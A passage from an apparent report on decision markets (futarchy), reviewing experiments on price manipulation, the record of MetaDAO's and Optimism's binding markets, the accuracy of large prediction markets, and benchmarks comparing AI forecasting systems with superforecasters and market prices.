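In an early experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), described in Deck, Lin and Porter's *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), people traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount it would not pay, and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out the payout. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew that these traders wanted a high price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. This fits Hanson and Oprea's model, in which manipulation that everyone expects does not affect the price.

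In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked observers, who couldn't trade, to forecast an asset's value by watching the market. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader had a private clue that was right two times in three. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the share of observers who predicted a particular value. These traders tried to push the price towards that value, but the researchers found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate.

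Deck and colleagues thought that the manipulators in both experiments had weak incentives, because each lost her own money by distorting the price while all of them shared the benefit. Deck and colleagues therefore used only one manipulator at a time. She knew the asset's true value, held a third of the money in the market and didn't keep her trading profits or bear her losses. Her pay depended only on how much the forecasters invested in the wrong outcome. She received $6.25 for a three-minute period if they invested half their budget wrongly and $12.50 if they invested all of it wrongly.

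Eight ordinary traders again each had a clue that was right two times in three. The table compares prices and forecasters' investments with the forecast someone would make after seeing all eight clues. A correlation of 1 means that prices or investments moved perfectly in step with that forecast, and 0 means that they were unrelated to it.

| | Correlation of prices with the full-information forecast | Correlation of investments with the full-information forecast |
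|---|---|---|
| No manipulator, normal funds | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No manipulator, extra funds | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Manipulator in 16 of 20 periods | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.08, depending on forecasters' experience |

When manipulators took part, forecasters could learn almost nothing from prices. Inexperienced forecasters did worse than if they had guessed, because they tended to invest more in an outcome when it was false.

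The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70 percent of the periods in which they were active, while the ordinary traders lost 9 percent of their money on average. Hanson argued that manipulators would lose money to traders who know more, but in this experiment the manipulators knew most. Deck and colleagues had also chosen them from among the better earners in earlier sessions and matched them against beginners. OldTek's chief executive might have a similar advantage, since he probably knows more about the company than most of the people trading against him.

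Deck and colleagues ran each version only once. The market with extra funds is the fairest comparison, because it had as much money as the market with an active manipulator. If the twenty periods were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 0.59 and 0.02 about 5 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that, because the same eight people traded in every period. Traders also knew that a manipulator might be present, which may have affected prices even in the four periods without one.

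The balance between offers to buy and offers to sell remained informative, and the most successful forecasters relied on it. Manipulators took part in 57 percent of trades but made only 22 percent of the offers, because they often accepted other people's. A decision rule could also use the balance of offers, but manipulators would then have a reason to post misleading offers.

In another experiment that Deck and colleagues summarise, Veiga and Vorsatz (2010) used a program that bought early and sold late, whether or not this was profitable. When the asset had a low value and some traders knew it, the program raised the average price but had no significant effect on the final price. A decision rule that used closing prices would have resisted this kind of manipulation better than one that averaged prices over the whole period.

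### Interested traders and wary managers

Gimpel and Teschner (2013), in *Collective Intelligence in Market-Based Social Decision Making*, tested traders who had a stake in the decision. These traders manipulated the market, made its information less reliable and led the decision maker to worse choices. In *Market-Based Collective Intelligence in Enterprise 2.0 Decision Making* (2014), they describe the information as only partly damaged. They found that the usual way of running such markets led to better decisions than choosing at random, but that another decision rule did better still. Their later work with Rothschild describes the usual practice as letting the decision maker consult the prices but also ignore them.

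The urn experiments removed the outside stake to isolate the effect of refunds. Together, the two lines of work suggest that a trader with an outside stake is a more immediate danger than one without, at least among people with little experience. She already knows which option she wants and which price to push, so she doesn't have to discover a subtle strategy based on refunds.

Manipulation can also do harm by making managers distrust accurate prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had people act as managers who could base their decisions on a market. When manipulators were present, managers relied on prices less than they should have. Suspicion of manipulation led to worse policies even when no one was manipulating the market. A binding decision rule would prevent managers from ignoring accurate prices, but it would also force them to follow prices they had good reason to distrust.

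### Pushing prices on 817 live markets

Laboratory markets are small and last only minutes. To see what happens over weeks, Rasooly and Rozzi traded in 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold for *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). They randomly chose whether to move each market's price up five points, down five points or not at all. The trades contained no information about the events, so any lasting difference between the groups had to come from the trades themselves or from chance.

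| Time after the trade | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders closed a quarter of the gap in the first week, but the gap shrank more slowly after that. The gap remaining after 60 days was about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If conditional markets behave the same way, someone could raise one plan's price by five points, lower its rival's by five, and still have more than half of that advantage two months later. That could reverse the ranking of two plans with similar prospects.

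Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence partly by the way traders learn from prices. In their model, a trader who sees a price *p* and previously believed the chance was *π* changes her belief to

*λp* + (1 − *λ*)*π*,

where *λ* is the weight she gives to the price. If *λ* is 0, she ignores the price and trades against the push. If *λ* is 1, she adopts the price as her own belief and has no reason to correct it. In simulations with *λ* at 1, the push never faded.

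The model predicts that manipulation is harder when traders have another source of estimates. When the same question was also on the forecasting site Metaculus, traders closed 47 percent of the gap in a week, compared with 23 percent otherwise, though chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. Markets with at least the median number of traders also recovered faster, closing 33 percent of the gap in a week, compared with 17 percent for the rest. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, traders closed only 37 percent of the gap in that time.

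The same reasoning may explain why an earlier experiment found almost no lasting effect. In the 1990s, Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that regular racegoers broadly agreed on what the odds should be. People trading on a city's new transport plan would have less relevant experience and might have no other forecast, so they would probably give more weight to the market price.

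Traders also stood to earn very little by correcting the Manifold prices. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market in which moving the price five points would have cost more than $2 worth of play money, which traders could convert only into donations to charity. In a market priced near 50 cents, a trader who knew the correct price could expect to earn at most about ten cents by restoring it. Some of the errors may have lasted because nobody found them worth correcting.

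A follow-up used 110 markets with a currency that traders could convert into dollars, less a 5 percent fee. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. For a typical push in a market priced near 50 cents, reversing it would have been worth about 60 cents to other traders. Prices again moved part of the way back. Among markets with recent trading, other traders had reversed 43 percent of the push after about a week, compared with 51 percent in the play-money markets. Real money made no clear difference, but the sample was small and 60 cents is a weak incentive.

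Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price push of a given size to last longer in very large markets, where it would cost more to reverse and might look more like informed trading. But busier markets recovered faster in their data, and a larger market offers more profit to anyone who corrects the price. They didn't test markets large enough to settle the question. They also made only one trade in each market, whereas a determined manipulator could trade again whenever the price began to recover.

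### From minutes to years

The low rate of lying in the urn experiments doesn't contradict the theorems, which describe the most profitable strategy. The experiments measured how often beginners found that strategy in a quarter of an hour, and they show that people don't automatically exploit a weakness worth a few cents to them. With thousands of dollars at stake, a trader could hire someone to look for such weaknesses or write a program to do it. The people who moved Bitcoin's price to win five-minute bets on Polymarket found a profitable manipulation without a researcher explaining the payouts to them.

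The laboratory results on traders with a stake in the decision conflict more directly. Manipulators failed when they had to bear their own losses and other traders could anticipate them, but succeeded when they had perfect information, a third of the market's money and no concern for trading profit. A contractor seeking approval for his own project could fall anywhere between these cases, depending on how much he knows, can spend and stands to gain.

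The urn experiments also can't show whether conditional markets combine scattered knowledge about a plan, because every trader already knew the exact odds. Decision selection bias could not arise in them, because the decision maker had no information that the traders lacked. The outcome was the colour of a ball, which the researchers could observe immediately and nobody could dispute.

None of the laboratory traders had to leave money in a market for years. Even Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that wouldn't settle by the end of 2025. They considered very distant markets less typical of other platforms, though they acknowledged that such markets might be easier to manipulate. If a ten-year contract trades near 50 cents and stakes earn no interest, correcting the price is worthwhile only if it is off by at least 31 points. A trader who knew that a manipulator had moved the price five points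 would therefore do better to leave it alone, unless she expected to sell early.

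## What real use has shown

Some organisations have published conditional prices but left the decision to people who could ignore them. Since late 2023, others have let the prices determine the decision, often with real money at stake. These markets ran for days or months, rather than minutes as in the laboratory, and many of the traders cared about the result. But the markets were not controlled experiments, so their records are harder to interpret than the laboratory results.

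### Markets that only advised

In 1996 the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, let people trade on how Bill Clinton would do against each of several possible Republican nominees. Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz later argued that the party could have used such prices to choose its candidate. They read the prices as a sign that Bob Dole was a weak opponent. The Republicans nominated Dole and he lost, but nobody learned how his rivals would have done.

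Wolfers and Zitzewitz warned against inferring causes from prices like these because of decision selection bias. For instance, if the party would nominate an outsider only after he had proved to be a strong campaigner, the price conditional on his nomination would overstate how well he would do if nominated today.

In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned a more ambitious advisory market, the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped to design. Traders would have forecast political and military events in the Middle East, including how they might depend on American policy. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, recalls that opponents in Congress objected to wagers on national security and said the market could aid terrorists. The Pentagon cancelled it almost at once, before it opened, so its accuracy was never tested, but the episode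 shows that a government may reject such a market for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have tried internal prediction markets. According to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), some trials went better than others, but all were small.

### How MetaDAO turns prices into decisions

The longest record of binding markets comes from MetaDAO, which launched in November 2023. It is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which keeps its treasury and decision rules in software on a blockchain. Most DAOs give each token one vote, but MetaDAO asks traders what its token, META, would be worth if a proposal passed and if it failed.

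Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* gives an example in which META trades at $1,000 in the ordinary market, $1,100 in the pass market and $900 in the fail market. A trader who deposits 1,000 digital dollars receives 1,000 pass-dollars and 1,000 fail-dollars, and can spend each kind only in its own market. When the vote ends, tokens on the winning side convert back into ordinary META or digital dollars, and tokens on the losing side become worthless.

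| What she does | If the proposal passes, she has | If it fails, she has |
|---|---|---|
| Buys META in the pass market only | 0.91 META | $1,000 |
| Buys META in the fail market only | $1,000 | 1.11 META |
| Buys META in both markets | 0.91 META | 1.11 META |

The split makes the refund automatic and lets a single deposit back bets in both markets. The three prices also imply a chance of passing, because the ordinary price should be the average of the other two, weighted by the chances of passing and failing. An ordinary price of $1,000 therefore implies even odds.

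The winning trader receives META itself, rather than a payment based on its price a year later, and can sell it immediately. This avoids the long wait for settlement, but the pass price reflects a plan's distant effects, such as those ten years away, only as well as buyers in the ordinary META market judge them.

The software compares average prices over the voting period, with each price weighted by how long it lasted. In an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, a proposal to cut a DAO's rewards by 70 percent passes only if the average pass price is at least 3 percent above the average fail price.

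Suppose voting lasts three days and both prices stay at $1.00 for the first 66 hours. Someone who starts pushing up the pass price six hours before the close must hold it at $1.36 to raise its average to $1.03. Averaging therefore makes a last-minute attack expensive, but it also reduces the effect of late news. If traders learned with six hours left that the proposal would raise the token's value by 10 percent, the average pass price would reach only about $1.01 and the proposal would fail.

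Traders in a DAO's decision markets also need someone to trade with. Pine Analytics' *The Bull Case for $META* explains that about half the money in a proposal's markets comes from the pool that normally supports trading in the project's token. Without that money, the proposer would have to fund a market maker alone, and many small decision markets would fail.

### What MetaDAO's traders have decided

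The amounts traded were small at first. *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, a report by the digital-asset investment firm Galaxy, counted $2.26 million in trading on MetaDAO's platform since May 2024. Sanctum, one of the projects that adopted the system, attracted 1,648 participants over four proposals. Two much better-known DAOs had fewer participants in all of 2024. Galaxy cautions that some of Sanctum's participants may have hoped to qualify for free tokens.

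According to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, trading on proposals grew from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, and the number of organisations launched on the platform rose from two to eight. Their tokens had a combined market value of $219 million, including $150 million for META.

In October 2026 Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of about $2.3 million. The $50.5 million isn't comparable with the $219 million, because a token's market value isn't money its holders can spend. In July 2026, for example, META had a market value of $108 million, but MetaDAO's treasury held only about $1.25 million, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. Galaxy says it may hold financial interests in assets it covers, and its total is best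 treated as an industry estimate, not an audited figure.

Pine Analytics, which was recommending META to investors, sorts the proposals on the platform into four kinds.

| Proposal | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Use the treasury to buy back tokens trading below the value of its assets | Passes almost always |
| Change the team's monthly spending allowance | Passes almost always |
| Pay a one-time cost, such as a security audit | Passes |
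| Sell tokens to the proposer below the market price | Usually fails |

The first and last kinds require little forecasting. Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens and $10 million in cash, and its tokens trade at $0.80. If it spends $2 million buying back 2.5 million tokens, the remaining $8 million belongs to 7.5 million tokens, or about $1.07 each. Traders can see from this arithmetic that the buyback should pass. Likewise, selling tokens cheaply to one person takes money from every other holder. The markets handled these cases sensibly, but such cases show little about whether traders can foresee the results of a complicated plan.

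Spending decisions do require such foresight, but the rules favour approval. A proposal sponsored by a project's own team passes unless the pass price is more than 3 percent below the fail price, so it can pass even when traders expect a small loss. For these proposals, the market blocks only plans that look clearly harmful. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the spending was worthwhile.

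Teams and traders disagree most often about liquidation, which closes a project and returns its remaining money to token holders. Pine Analytics thinks closing a project makes sense if traders value it at less than its assets, but adds that traders' judgment may not deserve that much trust until there are more and larger traders. A low price could reflect a bad project or just a lack of buyers.

According to *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Solana Compass's summary of a podcast with one of MetaDAO's founders, Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of META below its market price and spent $250,000 trying to move the markets in his favour. The proposal failed. Other traders evidently sold him enough to prevent the kind of attack described in *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*.

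MetaDAO's supporters cite this as proof that the system resists manipulation, but the attempt may have cost Hawkins far less than $250,000, because he got back whatever he had spent in the pass market.

MetaDAO's markets also don't control everything. One filing published by Blockworks says that all of MetaDAO's decisions go through decision markets, but another says that a service company directs the shared account that can upgrade the software, although a proposal can transfer that power. Traders can therefore overrule the company only as long as it runs the software they voted under.

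The design has spread even though MetaDAO's revenue fell by almost 80 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Blockworks Research describes Umia, a newer platform aimed partly at ventures run by AI agents, as largely a copy of MetaDAO for other blockchains.

### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism, a blockchain organisation, ran the closest thing to a direct test of decision markets against human judges. In 2025 it had a decision market and its usual Grants Council each choose five projects from the same list of 22. Each chosen project would receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The goal was to increase total value locked (TVL), the value of the assets users have deposited in a project. The trial counted only deposits on the Superchain, a group of blockchains linked to Optimism.

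In Optimism's futarchy trial, forecasters used play money to estimate how much each project's total value locked (TVL) would grow over 84 days if it received a grant. The five projects with the highest average price over the last 24 hours won grants. *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 5,898 trades by 430 people, after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots. Almost 89 percent of the forecasters had never taken part in Optimism's governance before.

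| Project | Market's rank and growth forecast | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1st, $59 million | 2nd |
| SuperForm | 2nd, $48 million | 3rd |
| Balancer & Beets | 3rd, $47 million | 6th |
| Avantis | 4th, $44 million | Outside the top ten |
| Polynomial | 5th, $41.2 million | Outside the top ten |
| Extra Finance | 7th, $39.7 million | 1st |
| Reservoir | 8th, $38.8 million | 5th |
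| Gyroscope | 10th, $37.4 million | 4th |

The market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's five. Two projects were on both lists, so the comparison rests on the other three from each. Most of the gap came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by a single point. One more point would have erased most of the market's lead. The organisers conclude that the market chose no worse than the council, and the data can't support a much stronger claim.

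The market was far less accurate about the amounts. It forecast total growth of about $239 million for its five winners. One commenter put the actual figure at about $31 million, and the organisers also say the forecast was roughly $200 million too high. Rocket Pool, the market's favourite, ended with no Superchain TVL. Forecasters seem to have confused deposits in the Rocket Pool project with use of its token in other projects, and the council made the same mistake.

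The organisers blame play money, since forecasters had nothing to lose by being too optimistic. Servan-Schreiber says his experiment more than twenty years ago disproved the claim that prediction markets need real money, so play money may not be the whole explanation. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) shows that prizes depended on profits, with a 75 percent weight on percentage gains. When forecasters start with free tokens and only the top-ranked win prizes, they may do better with a few extreme bets than with careful estimates. Projects in the contest could also bet on themselves to win a grant.

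The starting price may also have influenced the forecasts. Prices ran from 0 to 1, with 0.412 representing growth of $41.2 million, so the midpoint was $50 million. The market's top ten forecasts were all within $13 million of that midpoint, as one would expect if traders had moved prices only a little from where they opened. The organisers suspect that an initial figure of $50 million acted as an anchor.

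The trial's decision rule had a deeper flaw, which real money wouldn't have fixed. It ranked projects by their expected growth with a grant and never compared that with their expected growth without one. Suppose one project would grow by $40 million without a grant and $42 million with one, while another would grow by $5 million without a grant and $20 million with one. The rule would fund the first project, even though a grant would add only $2 million to its growth, compared with $15 million for the second.

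Optimism's follow-up, *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, suggests that this may have happened. It compared projects just above and below the market's cut-off, where the choice was close to random. Polynomial beat Silo to fifth place with a price of 0.41237 against 0.41201, a difference of about $36,000 in forecast growth. Funded projects seemed to grow more, but the effect, though still positive, was no longer statistically significant once the analysts adjusted for each project's growth before the grants. With only five funded projects and 17 others, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

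One person who voted in the council's selection objected that the council was a poor benchmark for the market. He said its strength is examining detailed plans, but it had received little more than a list of names, and he had left some of his choices blank. He thought random selection would have been a better control. The organisers replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process. Either way, the trial didn't test the market against a council working at its best.

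Optimism recommends that any repeat use real money, clearer questions, more projects and longer evaluation periods. The Uniswap Foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets* announced a follow-up with two grants of $450,000 each, again judged by growth in TVL.

### What large prediction markets add

Ordinary prediction markets offer much more data. Dickerson and colleagues (2026), in *PNAS*, examined about a million settled questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subjects and periods from hours to years. According to the abstract, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, events that these platforms gave a *p* percent chance happened about *p* percent of the time. But the study also found systematic errors in some "highly consequential areas".

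This property, called calibration, doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, notes that a market that gave every sports team a 50 percent chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A market that gave one team in each game a 100 percent chance and was wrong 1 percent of the time would be slightly miscalibrated but far more useful. The average squared error would be 0.25 for the first market and 0.01 for the second. Calibration is even less sufficient for choosing between plans, because two plans could both trade at 50 cents when one has a 30 percent chance of success and the other has a 70 percent chance.

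Comparisons with other forecasts give a more direct measure of what markets add. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) used five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities. After an hour of trading, the market's typical error was about 10 percent smaller than that of the best public forecast. Kalshi's forecasts of economic figures were comparable to established surveys, according to research cited in The Capital Spectator's *New Research Highlights Value Of Forecasts From Betting Markets*. Both kinds of question come up repeatedly and settle on official figures, so traders can learn from their mistakes, but they would not get that practice with a plan such as rebuilding a city's bus network.

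Markets do less well on political questions, which are closer to the ones a government would ask. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts and found that prices on political questions stayed too close to 50 percent. If conditional prices did the same, they would understate the difference between a good plan and a bad one, though the better plan could still rank first. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* describes a study of 2,500 markets by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang, who ranked Polymarket as the least accurate of the exchanges they compared and Kalshi as the second least accurate.

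A large crowd may matter less than a few good traders. According to The Jerusalem Post, Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that about 3 percent of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. If the same share held among Optimism's 430 forecasters, about 13 people would have accounted for most of that movement. A market on an obscure plan might not attract any traders this good.

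Polymarket's order book shows how precise its prices are. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, studied 600 markets, including the hundred with the most trading. For contracts priced near 50 cents, the typical gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was about 2 cents. If two conditional markets each had that gap, their middle prices would have to differ by more than 2 cents before the best offer to buy one plan's contract exceeded the best offer to sell the other's. For contracts on unlikely events, priced under 10 cents, the gap was proportionally much wider, at about 18 percent of the price.

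The typical market had the equivalent of about 32 equally active traders posting offers, though a few had the equivalent of only three. Dubach also found that the public data feed correctly showed whether a buyer or a seller had started a trade only about 59 percent of the time. An organiser who watched the feed for manipulation would therefore often misread whether buyers or sellers were moving the price.

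A market on public policy would probably do worse than even these figures suggest. Cryptocurrency and sport made up 82 percent of the sample, and politics, business and entertainment had fewer than ten markets each. The random part of the sample also included only markets with at least 100 trades. The settled questions in Dickerson's study have a related limitation, because none of their answers depended on whether an organisation followed the price.

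One finding about Polymarket bears directly on distant plans. In a three-way race, a set of "yes" contracts, one on each candidate, always pays $1, so traders can profit if the set costs less, but they have to hold it until the race is decided. "No" contracts on candidates A and B together pay the same as $1 plus a "yes" on candidate C, and Polymarket lets traders swap the two "no" contracts for the $1 and the "yes" immediately. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found that mispricing was rarer and seemed to disappear faster where traders could use this swap.

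Of the $1.12 million that traders earned from such errors, 97 percent came from the immediate swap and $32,000 from waiting for settlement. None of these profits depended on who won. If traders pass up guaranteed gains because they would have to wait, they are even less likely to correct a forecast when the profit is uncertain and ten years away.

### The plan nobody tried

Every settled question on Polymarket gives evidence about how accurate its price was, but in a decision market, only the forecast for the adopted plan can be checked against what happened.

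The winners' forecasts also tend to be too high, even if traders are right on average, because an organisation that picks the highest of many uncertain estimates is more likely to pick an overestimate. This can't be the main reason for Optimism's very large overestimate, since the forecasts were too high for all the projects, but it would affect any similar contest.

MetaDAO's record can look more convincing than it is. When a proposal passes, pass-META becomes META, so META starts trading near its price in the pass market. That agreement follows from the rules and doesn't show that the forecast was right. Later prices also depend on whatever else happens to the token. In July 2026, META rose by roughly 20 percent around its listing on Upbit, a Korean exchange. A listing during a vote should raise the pass and fail prices alike and leave the gap between them intact, but it obscures the effect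 of earlier decisions.

Suppose good decisions raise a token's price by 3 percent on average, while other events typically move it by 50 percent over the following quarter. Even if those movements were independent, a DAO would need about 1,100 decisions for the average effect to be twice its standard error. It could isolate the effect of the decisions better by comparing proposals that barely passed with others that barely failed, as Optimism did with its grants. But that would require many close votes and would provide little evidence about proposals that won easily.

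A token's price may also be the wrong measure. Galaxy's *Prediction Markets' Next Frontier* argues that a blockchain's token can't guide grants to applications whose success doesn't make the token more valuable. Traders then have no reason to buy it in support of a good grant. Galaxy therefore expects decision markets to suit new organisations, which can tie their tokens to their results from the start. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, suggests that for a DAO with purely economic aims, the right decision is arguably the one that maximises the token's price. That standard is reasonable for token holders who want a return, but it would also approve a plan that enriched them at the expense of users.

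MetaDAO's oldest decisions were only about three years old in late 2026. It was too soon to tell whether its traders had foreseen a plan's effects ten years later, even if those effects could be separated from everything else that affected the token's price.

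## How well AI systems forecast and trade

A market on one city's bus routes may attract none of the few skilled traders who keep large markets accurate. AI systems could trade in it instead if they forecast well enough, since they can study any question for very little money. By late 2026 the best systems predicted ordinary events weeks or months ahead about as well as expert human forecasters. Much less is known about how well they predict the effects of a plan.

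### Against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Software generates its "dataset" questions from public statistics such as economic series, share prices and records of armed conflict. Its "market" questions come from forecasting sites such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Nobody knows the answers when the systems submit their forecasts, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. A system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after submitting, so its first ranking is based on at most seven weeks of events.

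ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result, and adjusts it for question difficulty because forecasters answer different questions. The leaderboard converts this into an index from 0 to 100, on which an uninformed guess scores 50, according to Epoch AI. In early July 2026 the superforecasters' median forecast scored 69.3. The AI company Lightning Rod reported 67.7 for its own model, Foresight-v3.

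The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed quickly. In 2025 the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In about April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* still put the best AI at 0.059 on market questions and superforecasters at 0.039. By July a system from the start-up Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on those questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Over all questions, Cassi's system was slightly behind, but if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 41 percent of the time.

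The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems were being compared with a fixed human score. One superforecaster quoted in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* added that if enough systems are tested, one will eventually reach the human score by luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 17 submissions that ranked above superforecasters on dataset questions in July, although those rankings were preliminary and quick access to data helps on many of the questions.

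Metaculus avoids comparing AI systems with an old human score by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 forecasting programs, or bots, answered 297 yes-or-no, multiple-choice or numerical questions about events from January to May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus asked ten professional forecasters to answer 99 of the questions and hid their forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten bots with the best results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones couldn't influence the choice, and compared their combined forecasts with those of the professionals.

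The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to the actual result. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the result about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season in which the two teams competed.

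| Season | Bot team's score | Probability given to the result, compared with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% less |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% less |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% less |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% less |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less |

The reported *p*-value for the summer, 0.935, implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could be ahead by as much as 6. Individual professionals still had an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot, though professionals as a group took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places on August 20, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds such agents.

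### Against market prices

A trader profits only from information the price doesn't already reflect, so a system that forecasts as well as an expert may still make no money in a market. ForecastBench's market questions are a poor test of whether a system could profit, because forecasters see the current price and can repeat it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none beat it by more than luck could explain across so many tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median.

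Vaticinus Research (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the information models added to a busy market's price stayed near zero from 2024 to 2026. In the only human round available, superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The human result can look strong here but inconclusive in Dominus's analysis because Dominus used a stricter test, which allows for 527 comparisons.

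Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on Kalshi's markets, also shows models the price and news gathered by a search program. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events that settled before October 11, 2025, three quarters of them in sports. The models made their forecasts before anyone knew the results, and the researchers discarded forecasts made in the last three hours. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Some models beat the market when the event was far off, but prices adjusted to late news faster than the models did.

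A test in which the model has no price to copy is more useful for judging how it would do in a new market on a plan. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) hid the price from ten models and asked them about 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life. All the markets settled after the models' training data ended, and the search tool returned only pages dated before the forecast. This protects against leaked outcomes less well than live forecasting does, because a page with the wrong date could reveal the result.

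Each score below is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A score of 0.167 means the model's average squared error was 16.7 percent smaller than the market's, and a negative score means the model's error was larger.

| Point in the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.167 | +0.085 |
| One quarter | +0.059 | −0.095 |
| Halfway | −0.136 | −0.344 |
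| Three quarters | −0.165 | −0.595 |
| Just before closing | −0.829 | −0.960 |

The models did best in markets with few trades and a price that reflected little research, and a market on an obscure plan would probably stay that way. They also did well when the price was between 40 and 60 cents, where Claude's squared error was 30 percent smaller than the market's. Newer models have since replaced both models, so the scores themselves are out of date, but the pattern is easy to explain. Early prices don't reflect all the public information, and a program that reads quickly can find what is missing.

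Political questions were an exception. All ten models did worse than the market on them, and web search made seven models even worse. Without search, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market, but with search its squared error was 48 percent larger. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error for these comparisons, and each subject had only 30 markets. The typical market lasted 89 days and the longest 337, so the study can't show whether a model would beat an early price on a ten-year plan.

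### Questions that begin with "if"

Few tests have measured how well AI systems forecast what would happen if someone adopted a plan. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions around late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The models sometimes seemed not to understand what a condition was. The institute's experts told Alexander in November 2026 that they expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions. They were preparing a new benchmark. At least three companies, FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, already sell conditional forecasts.

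A conditional forecast from an AI can suffer from decision selection bias, just as a market price can. Alexander's remedy is to ask the AI for a separate forecast for every combination of background conditions, such as whether the economy was already weak or the country was at war. Doing this with markets would have required 1,024 of them per candidate, but an AI can make that many forecasts without waiting for anyone to trade. The forecasts will still be wrong if the list of conditions omits a factor that matters, and Alexander knows of no study of how well this works for the one company that tries something similar.

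The Institute's researchers are testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like to find the true effect of that decision. They can also compare how accurate a model is on ordinary, conditional and causal questions. A good result would show that a model can distinguish the three kinds of question, but it would give less assurance about its forecasts for a school reform, because the game has fixed rules.

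Plans also involve situations with little precedent, which forecasters predict less well. Alexander's example is AI progress, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but it solved one.

### From a forecast to a profit

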